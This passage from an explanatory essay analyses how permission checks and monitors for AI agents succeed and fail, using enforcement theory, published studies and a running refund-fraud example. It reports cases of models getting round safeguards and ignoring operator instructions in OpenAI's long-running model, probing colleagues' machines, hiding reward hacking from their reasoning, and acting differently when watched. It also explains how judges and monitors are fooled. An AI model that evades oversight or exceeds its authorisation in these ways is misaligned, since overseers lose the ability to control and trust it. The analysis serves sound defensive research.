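and the average is two. Each one usually costs only a retry, so this is tolerable. If every false block ended the session, hardly any long task would finish.

In practice, the errors are probably not independent. A classifier that misunderstands the purpose of a task may block several steps of it in a row. If false blocks came in clusters of five, only about a third of 500-call sessions would contain any, but those sessions would soon reach the limit of three blocks in a row and interrupt the user. A few sessions can therefore be very frustrating even when the average rate of false blocks is low.

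The chance of a miss also grows with the number of attempts. An agent that attempts five different overeager actions, each with a 17% chance of getting through, has about a 61% chance of completing at least one. The fallback helps only if the classifier blocks enough of the other attempts.

### Are people any better?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

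People also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation. Part of the drop could also occur because people who approve without reading get through more requests, and so make up more of the group that reaches fifty.

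In this study, people blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who sees only a few difficult cases might do much better. Claude Code users don't approve everything automatically. They reject only 3% of individual requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

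The study has clear limits. Anthropic sells auto mode, which did better in the study. The testers worked on artificial tasks in a test environment and had less to lose than programmers protecting their own work. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the question of consent, which had caused most of the earlier misses, was largely left untested. Each session had only one planted command, so the study can't show how well people or auto mode would notice a harmful series of actions. It is good evidence that bored people check actions poorly, but much weaker evidence that auto mode will catch 89% of dangerous actions in real work.

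Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to check them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the sessions with manual approval may have been riskier from the start. The percentages cover only flagged sessions and would presumably be much lower across all sessions.

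Two outside organisations also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

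Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation.

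### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

Researchers independent of Anthropic have found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The user's aim was clear, but the request didn't specify exactly what the agent could act on. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the authorised scope.

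Part of the problem was that 37% of all the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

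*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Codex's check missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) and blocked 10% of authorised ones, while Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%. Codex and Qwen Code therefore blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorised ones. The researchers could not show that any of the three checks distinguished between the two better than chance.

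These results are poor, but the checks often had no way to know the right answer. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned.

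Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files, which part of the system and which component the agent could change. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checks again, with and without this sentence:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
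| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence thus reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter or more lenient setting can't normally do. (Claude Code's figure is 67% here and 54% earlier because the classifier gave different answers the second time it judged the same 24 actions.) The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

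Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of this information, and Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions when they used one. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the reasoning step and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

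Some errors remained even when the scope was clear. Codex's check rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Checkers also made errors when they lacked information. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner is named in an earlier tool result. In a test across several models, checkers missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations without those results and 4% with them.

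That last finding suggests a drawback of auto mode, which withholds tool results to protect the classifier from planted instructions. Yang and colleagues did not test planted instructions against the checker, so their experiment shows the benefit of providing tool results but not the risk. One compromise could be to give the classifier a few verified facts, such as who owns a job, instead of the full results.

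The tests used deliberately ambiguous tasks and a small sample of 24 actions, so they don't show that auto mode misses half of all dangerous actions. The researchers took the sentences they added to each request from the answer key, so nothing was missing. Real users forget things, so they shouldn't expect an 8% miss rate from adding a sentence themselves. Anthropic's own analysis and the independent tests agree on the main weakness, which is that the checks often can't tell what the user has authorised.

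### When the command hides its effect

Even a clear authorisation doesn't help if the check can't determine what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. The command runs instructions stored in the project, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

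Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same models for both. On 682 tasks with various dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks with a harmless tool, so its lower harm rate wasn't just the result of blocking more. However, Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm test, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI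 model instead of Anthropic's. The comparison is therefore more informative about what each method can detect than about the product people use.

A trial run works only for effects that the system can undo. Caper's test environment has no internet access because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. Similarly, the shop couldn't issue a real refund as a trial. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look benign, but they did not test this. Even if the shop could simulate its refunds safely, the record for each one would show $45 going to a customer, as the agent requested.

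## Which harmful sequences can a check with memory block?

An action check can depend on what the agent has already done, as the shop's daily cap does. The shop could also keep a running total of refunds for each customer account and block any refund that would bring the total above $100.

If all forty $45 refunds went to one account, the first two would bring its total to $90. The third would bring it to $135, so the check would block it, even though it is within the $50 limit per refund. The shop would lose $90 instead of $1,800. But if the refunds went to forty different accounts, each account's total would stop at $45 and neither rule would block anything.

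Memory therefore lets an action check stop some harmful sequences but not others. Computer scientists have known roughly which kinds it can stop since 2000, from work on ordinary software.

### Rules that a history can break for good

Any rule about an agent's behaviour divides the possible histories of its actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. With some rules, every unacceptable history reaches a point after which nothing the agent does can make it acceptable again. Computer scientists call the steps up to that point a bad prefix, and they call a rule of this kind a safety property. In symbols, let *P* be the set of acceptable histories and x≤n the first *n* steps of a history *x*. Then *P* is a safety property if

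for every x ∉ P there is an n such that x≤n·y ∉ P for every continuation y.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The $100 limit is a safety property, because once the agent has paid $135 to an account, no later step changes the fact that it broke the limit. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come no matter how long a customer has waited.

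In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule classifies each run of the program on its own, because the monitor has no information about how other runs might have gone. Write P̂(x) for "run *x* is acceptable".
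- Later steps can't repair a breach, because the program might stop before it reaches them. If a finite run *t* is unacceptable, so is every continuation: ¬P̂(t) ⇒ ¬P̂(t·y) for all *y*.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps: ¬P̂(x) ⇒ ¬P̂(x≤i) for some *i*.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, because every unacceptable run has an unacceptable beginning (the third condition) and that beginning is a bad prefix (the second condition). So monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

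A check often needs very little memory to block a harmful sequence. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file yet. Listing every way the program could send a message is harder, since some may be deep inside the system.

### What a check can enforce with perfect information

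*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this work to agents. The check runs before each irreversible action and can allow or block it. It can also look up the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. The theorem assumes these answers are always right.

A good check must be sound and transparent, in the terms of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). A sound check never lets the agent break the rule, and a transparent check never interferes with an agent that is following it. For example, a check that blocks every action is sound but not transparent.

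Ray's Theorem 1 states which rules a check can enforce while meeting both requirements. For any rule *P* that allows at least one history,

P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

A check can enforce a safety property P exactly when it can represent the set of acceptable histories, Good(P), which consists of the histories that contain no bad prefix. RA[T; Π] is the collection of sets of histories that a certain kind of simple program can recognise. The program has a fixed number of internal states, a few stored values and a counter for each item it tracks, such as an account. *T* is the set of tests it may run on these values and counters, and Π is the set of questions whose answers it can look up.

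One half of the proof constructs a check that runs the program for recognising acceptable histories and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The other half shows that if the rule is not a safety property, no transparent check can be sound. In that case, some unacceptable history has no bad prefix, so at every step the agent could still finish acceptably. A transparent check has to allow each of those steps, and therefore allows the whole unacceptable history. Ray shows that this remains true even if the check decides at random or replaces the agent's action with another one.

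The shop's running total meets the theorem's conditions. If *s* is the amount already refunded to an account and *v* is the proposed refund, the check allows the refund when *s* + *v* ≤ 100. It needs to store only one number per account.

Ray's own version of this rule resets the total each day. That is a natural choice, since loyal customers would otherwise use up their allowance, but an account could then receive $90 a day and reach $1,800 on the twentieth day without being blocked.

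Enforcing a set of rules is also easier than checking in advance whether they could ever block anything. A company might want to check this because a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up. A program can always answer it for caps on totals that only rise and for simple rules about order. This is a reason to keep rules simple even when a system could enforce more complex ones.

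### When the harm is something that never happens

The theorem rules out enforcing some reasonable requirements, such as Ray's example, "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the agent has paid and nobody has confirmed the payment, the rule is not yet broken, because a confirmation could arrive at the next step. This remains true however many steps pass, so the rule has no bad prefix.

If the check blocks the first payment, it interferes with an agent that would have gone on to get the confirmation. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money has gone and the rule is broken. More memory of past actions wouldn't help, because the right decision depends on what the agent does next.

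A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ligatti and colleagues prove that monitors that can delay actions and release them later can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Holding the payment isn't possible in Ray's setting, because the check has to return a decision immediately and the payment is irreversible, but it is possible for a shop that sends its refunds in a nightly batch.

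Otherwise, the shop can change the rule to require confirmation before payment, or to forbid a second payment while the first is unconfirmed. Both rules are safety properties. The second rule leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, which is probably good enough for a $45 refund.

Adding a deadline is of limited use. "Confirm every payment within an hour" is a safety property, since a payment followed by an hour without confirmation is a bad prefix. But the final step of that prefix is the passage of time, which no check can block. Blocking can stop an agent's harmful actions, but it can't make the agent do something it has neglected, such as confirming the payment. Schneider had already noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made it precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the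 paper's example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it can't ensure that the system will fulfill a user's request within three time units.

### Rules about order

Many company rules concern the sequence of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. In their retail example, the agent can open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

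When the model drafts a tool call, Agent-C adds the draft to the history so far, and a logic solver tests whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, the draft would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model write another. If the model's internals are accessible, Agent-C can go back to a point partway through the draft instead of starting again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated retail tasks, with the shop's policy also written in the model's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 7% of the tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. With Agent-C, it also completed more tasks within the policy, 80.5% compared with 76.5%. In another 17 tasks, the simulated customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. The agent caused the intended harm in five of these tasks without Agent-C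 and in none with it.

The perfect compliance is expected, as with the guard in *LeanGuard*. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more impressive. The gain was much larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, which went from 25.5% to 53.3%. Ordinary tasks took that model 44% longer on average, at about eight minutes each.

Agent-C also accepts rules that require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. The limit that Ray describes applies to these rules. Agent-C can test whether the agent could still close the file, but it can't make the agent do so. If the agent ends the session with the file open, Agent-C records an error, and its guarantee covers only sessions that end without an error.

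### What influenced an action

A check can't enforce some rules from the order of events alone. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract and later emails a supplier. The email might contain details from the contract, or it might be about something else.

A monitor can't enforce "no confidential information may influence an outside email" exactly. Whether a confidential contract influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the contract had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. This is why Schneider's first condition excludes rules about information flow. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless emails.

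*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that takes this approach. FORGE maintains a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. It treats everything in the conversation a model receives as a possible influence on what the model writes next. Before an action runs, FORGE traces the links backwards. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the links lead back to both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The links can pass through several agents, so the rule still applies if one agent read the file and another is sending the email.

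One test of FORGE used a team of five agents that searches US drug labels for evidence of side effects. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could read the labels, and approval given in one session did not carry over to the next. When the agents had this rule only as an instruction, they made 40 unauthorised requests over 15 trials and broke the rule in every trial. With FORGE, no unauthorised requests went through. When FORGE blocked a request, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, which increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

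In a second test, stricter rules left more ordinary tasks unfinished. The test used AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks with prompt injection attacks, and the older GPT-4o as the agent. One FORGE policy checked whether the user had asked for an action and where the action's details came from. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. A cruder policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. It allowed slightly fewer attacks but reduced completion to 33.2%. FORGE enforced both policies, so most of the difference in completion came from how the rules were written.

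This graph would help less with the forty refunds if each took place in a separate session. No refund influenced another, so no links would connect them.

### Steps that aren't tool calls

A check on tool calls also misses mistakes that agents make in conversation. An agent that supports phone customers may spend most of its time telling them what to try. If it skips the diagnosis and suggests the wrong fix, there may be no tool call to block.

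Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, define a first deviation as the first step after which the agent can no longer complete the procedure correctly. In Schneider's terms, this step completes a bad prefix. They prove that even a perfect check can guarantee a correct procedure only if it runs before every possible first deviation. A check on tool calls is therefore enough only when every first deviation is one of the calls it covers.

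The PolicyGuide system converts a company's policy into a chart of steps and branches. Each time the customer writes, a second model identifies which steps the agent has completed for each open request. It stops at the first unfinished step and gives the agent instructions for that step. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the chart, so the second model doesn't have to reconstruct it from the whole conversation.

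The main test used simulated customers, with GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the second model. It measured the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same researchers, reads the full conversation but acts only when the agent is about to change a record.

| Domain | No safeguard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
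| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail gain could be due to chance. The telecom gain is large, as the theorem would suggest, since the telecom policy depends most on the order of steps. Giving the agent the chart helped much less than using PolicyGuide. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent succeeded on 25% with no safeguard, 32.5% with the chart in its instructions and 67.5% with PolicyGuide.

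An agent can also reach the right result by a bad procedure. Kang and colleagues checked the order of steps in 160 telecom runs, using criteria that two of them had drawn up independently and then reconciled. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of the runs reached the right result with the steps in the right order, compared with 17.5% without a safeguard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuide gives up certainty for this wider coverage, because a model judges whether each step is complete and can be wrong. Most of its output is advice, but it does intercept the first unauthorised change to a record after each customer message. If the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version they tested. PolicyGuide also costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is expensive for a dispute over a $45 refund.

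### Harm that the rules don't describe

All these checks need someone to state what the agent should or shouldn't do. Palumbo and colleagues point out that enforcing a policy can't supply a necessary condition that the policy leaves out. The shop could cap refunds in every way it can think of, and its agent could still talk customers out of refunds they are owed, because nobody anticipated this and wrote a rule against it.

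Other rules are clear but hard to apply. One of Ray's examples forbids an agent to email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Looking up the list is easy, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes a classifier or a model. Because these make mistakes, Theorem 1 no longer guarantees anything about real personal information. The company has to trade missed violations against false blocks, and however it combines the same evidence, there is a limit to how far it can reduce both.

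That trade-off can be poor. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each model's threshold to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%. Every model blocked everything, partly because each threshold was set with only 17 or 18 harmful examples, too few for the method to guarantee a rate that low for any model. At a target of 10%, one of the stronger models missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

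The judges were also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short statement that an administrator had already approved the request, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Blocking can change what an agent tries next, so error rates measured on recorded behaviour may not hold in use.

Finally, a check can keep a total only if someone has decided what to count. A check that counts by account does not add together refunds sent to forty different accounts. A limit per card would catch them if the accounts shared a card, but the fraudster could then use more cards, and the shop could start counting by delivery address. Each new total catches another pattern of fraud, but also more honest customers like the school with the tablet covers. If the school's refunds and the fraudster's look the same in the records, any check that relies on those records must treat them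 the same.

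## Why are harmful trajectories hard to recognise?

In July 2026 OpenAI described what happened when its staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour it got round restrictions that should have stopped it and opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

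In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to obtain them. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, but the model got around it. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored limited access only after building new tests and a monitor that follows whole trajectories.

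Both cases look obvious in hindsight. Anyone who read the Slack instruction and then the pull request would see the problem at once. But in a long session the two may be hours apart, and another agent might not explain itself so openly.

### Clues a long way apart

Coding agents routinely open pull requests, and one may be wrong only because of an earlier instruction. To detect this, a monitor has to compare a late action with early text. The number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the trajectory's length. A trajectory of 40 steps contains 780 pairs of steps, and one of 4,000 steps contains about 8 million. A monitor does not need to examine every pair, but it has to choose which ones to examine before it is clear which ones matter.

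Many monitors are language models, so they may share the weaknesses of the models they watch. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs got longer, though training them for this helped. A monitor that reads the same long record could easily have the same problem. A developer could give the monitor a summary, but the summary may leave out the one line that matters. For example, "Issued routine refunds within policy" would accurately summarise the afternoon on which the shop lost $1,800, but a monitor could not detect the loss from it.

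Some failures also appear only when one session combines several tasks. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents for broken business rules. The system ran about 1,500 simulated conversations with each of two models, and built each conversation around a single rule. It caught the agents breaking 89 rules with one model and 121 with the other. Three existing test methods together found only 26 and 49, but AgenTest had missed about half or more of these. Most of the missed failures came from long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation, and testing one rule at a time did not reproduce them.

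### The same steps for different reasons

An agent that opens a file of customer addresses and then sends an email may be stealing data or arranging a delivery. How much a step reveals depends on how much more often it occurs in harmful sessions than in harmless ones:

odds of harm after *n* steps = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is how many times more likely step *i* is in a harmful session than in a harmless one, given the steps before it. If a step is equally likely in both, rᵢ is 1 and the odds don't change, even after forty such steps.

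Small differences add up. If each step is 10% more likely in a harmful session than in a harmless one, forty steps multiply the odds of harm by about 45, so a record can be incriminating even when no single step is. But this works only if the monitor's likelihood ratios are roughly right. If the true ratio for each step is 1 and the monitor uses 1.1, it will overestimate the odds of harm by a factor of about 45 after forty steps.

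One case that OpenAI's new monitor missed is hard to interpret in this way. The model noticed that something it had been using was no longer running. It then logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried but failed to log in to some that belonged to colleagues. An engineer looking for a missing computing job might do much the same. OpenAI decided that the model had no good reason to do this and rated the incident as low-severity.

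### Rules that nobody wrote down

A monitor with a perfect record of an agent's actions may still be unable to tell whether those actions were allowed. In an example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions required it to identify the customer, and the booking tool required a reservation number, but neither stated that the customer had to own the reservation.

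Some of the rules that the agents broke appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions. These unstated rules made up 51% of the broken rules with one model and 36% with the other, and they accounted for 17 of the 19 violations in which an agent acted on something that belonged to another customer. Similarly, in the tests of permission checks in coding agents, most out-of-scope actions broke a limit that the user had never mentioned.

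A monitor could try to guess the missing rules. AgenTest asks a language model what a business of that kind would expect, and human reviewers judged 81% of the resulting rules correct. That accuracy is good enough for a testing tool whose findings people review, but much less suitable for a live monitor, because roughly one in five rules would be wrong. AgenTest's errors included a ban on post-office-box addresses, which nothing in the source material supported, and a ban on duplicate items, which the shop's exchange tool explicitly allowed.

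Instructions can also conflict, as they did in the speedrun. OpenAI's own instruction was narrower and came from the people the model was working for, so it is reasonable to say it should have taken precedence. But the model also had a written instruction to do what it did, and a monitor that searched the record for some form of permission would have found it.

### When the result looks fine

Perhaps a company could check only the final result and ignore the steps the agent took. If the database is correct at the end of the session, those steps may not seem to matter.

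Quan and colleagues found that, with both models they tested, about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule were undetectable from the final state alone. In 42% of the rule-breaking runs with one model and 37% with the other, the database had not changed. In the rest of the undetectable runs, the agent left the database in a state that an agent that followed the rules could also have produced. For example, if an agent changes a booking without waiting for the customer to say yes, the booking looks the same as if the customer had agreed.

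The 60% is a share of runs, not of distinct rules. It comes from simulations of an airline, a shop and a phone company in which researchers deliberately put agents in awkward situations, so the share in real work could be quite different. But it is unlikely to be close to zero, because many kinds of misconduct change nothing, such as reading a private solution and closing the file.

The opposite can also happen, as when the agent reported a flight booking that didn't exist, so a monitor needs both the transcript and the database. Even both may not be enough in the shop's case, because its accounts would show forty correctly entered refunds.

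### One harmful session in 100,000

Serious harm is also rare, at least for now, and this has a large effect on what an alarm means. Suppose that a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

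Reviewers would have to read about 112 alarms for each real case. People soon stop reading permission requests properly, so reviewers would probably dismiss some real cases along with the false alarms.

Even if the monitor caught every harmful trajectory, its precision would rise only to 1%. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1,000 in a million to about 9 in a million.

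The same monitor looks very different when harm is more common:

| Share of trajectories that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 8.1%, as in the StepShield test set | 99% |
| 1.2% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.001%, as in the example above | 0.9% |

A developer could therefore publish a precision of 99% for a monitor whose alarms in real use would nearly all be false. The 1.2% row is realistic, since agents broke the rule under test in 1.2% of runs in AgenTest's first round, when the simulated customers behaved in the default way. A monitor this accurate would be usable for everyday rule-breaking at that rate, but its precision would be lowest for the rare, serious harms that people most want to catch.

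Having a second monitor review the flagged sessions helps less when both monitors tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, for a precision of 89%. But different monitors will often flag the same legitimate sessions, such as the school's refunds for its tablet covers. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed a fifth of the false alarms, 2,000 of them would remain and precision would be about 4%.

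An alarm also takes longer to justify when harmful sessions are rarer. When 1 in 100 of the shop's sessions was fraudulent, a manager who wanted to be 90% sure of fraud had to wait for the sixth refund to the same card. If only 1 in 100,000 is fraudulent, the manager has to wait for the eleventh, and by then the shop has lost $495 instead of $270.

### Few examples to learn from

A developer needs examples of harmful trajectories to train a monitor, or even to choose its threshold. If 1 in 100,000 sessions is harmful, a reviewer who reads random sessions for five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours on average, roughly four years of full-time work, to find one.

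Developers look for failures where they expect them, or provoke them. When Quan and colleagues varied how their simulated customers behaved, the share of runs with a broken rule rose from 1.2% in the first round to 7.7% over all three rounds. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but it mostly finds the kinds of failure that somebody thought to provoke. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the incidents involving its long-running model. The company built new tests from those incidents, but had only a small set to replay.

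The labels may be wrong, too. IntellAgent, one of the older test methods, uses a language model to judge each conversation. It reported 200 violations with one of the two agent models, and human reviewers confirmed 93 of them. If a developer had trained a monitor on those labels without checking them, more than half of its "harmful" examples would have been false. AgenTest's checks did much better, with 161 of 195 reports confirmed. However, each check looked for violations of one rule chosen in advance, which is rarely possible when monitoring real sessions.

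### Reading the reasoning

Harmful trajectories are easier to recognise when the monitor has evidence of why the agent is acting, and the chain of thought often provides it. Suppose the shop's agent writes that several accounts share a card and that it will keep each refund under $50 to avoid review. The monitor can then tell that the agent is avoiding review on purpose, which it could not tell from the forty payments alone.

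In March 2025 an OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch cheating on coding tasks far more effectively than reading its actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model did the reading. A later and broader evaluation, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A company could replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length and get similar ability with more for the monitor to read, but this would use more compute.

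All of this depends on the model writing down its reasoning, including the part that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. A model might learn to do the hard part without writing it down, or write at length but leave out the incriminating part. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as it may well be in the shop's case.

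### Is the reasoning becoming less useful?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, has been measuring both possibilities. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

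In a test of how much models can do without writing out their working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are. A plan that needs less thought than this might leave little or no trace in the model's written reasoning.

The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models do this in normal use, without such instructions.

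In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, whose title sums up the finding. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, based largely on tests that instructed it to evade monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. Better text prediction and certain changes to architecture can let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

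The trend is not perfectly smooth. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed when the model came out because the test for this did not exist yet.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them about a monitor. If models do reason differently when watched, developers can't assume that reasoning from a test resembles reasoning from ordinary work.

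### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can unintentionally make harmful trajectories harder to recognise. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, a behaviour called reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

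Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. On its own, this would have looked like a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that the features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If that figure is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled:

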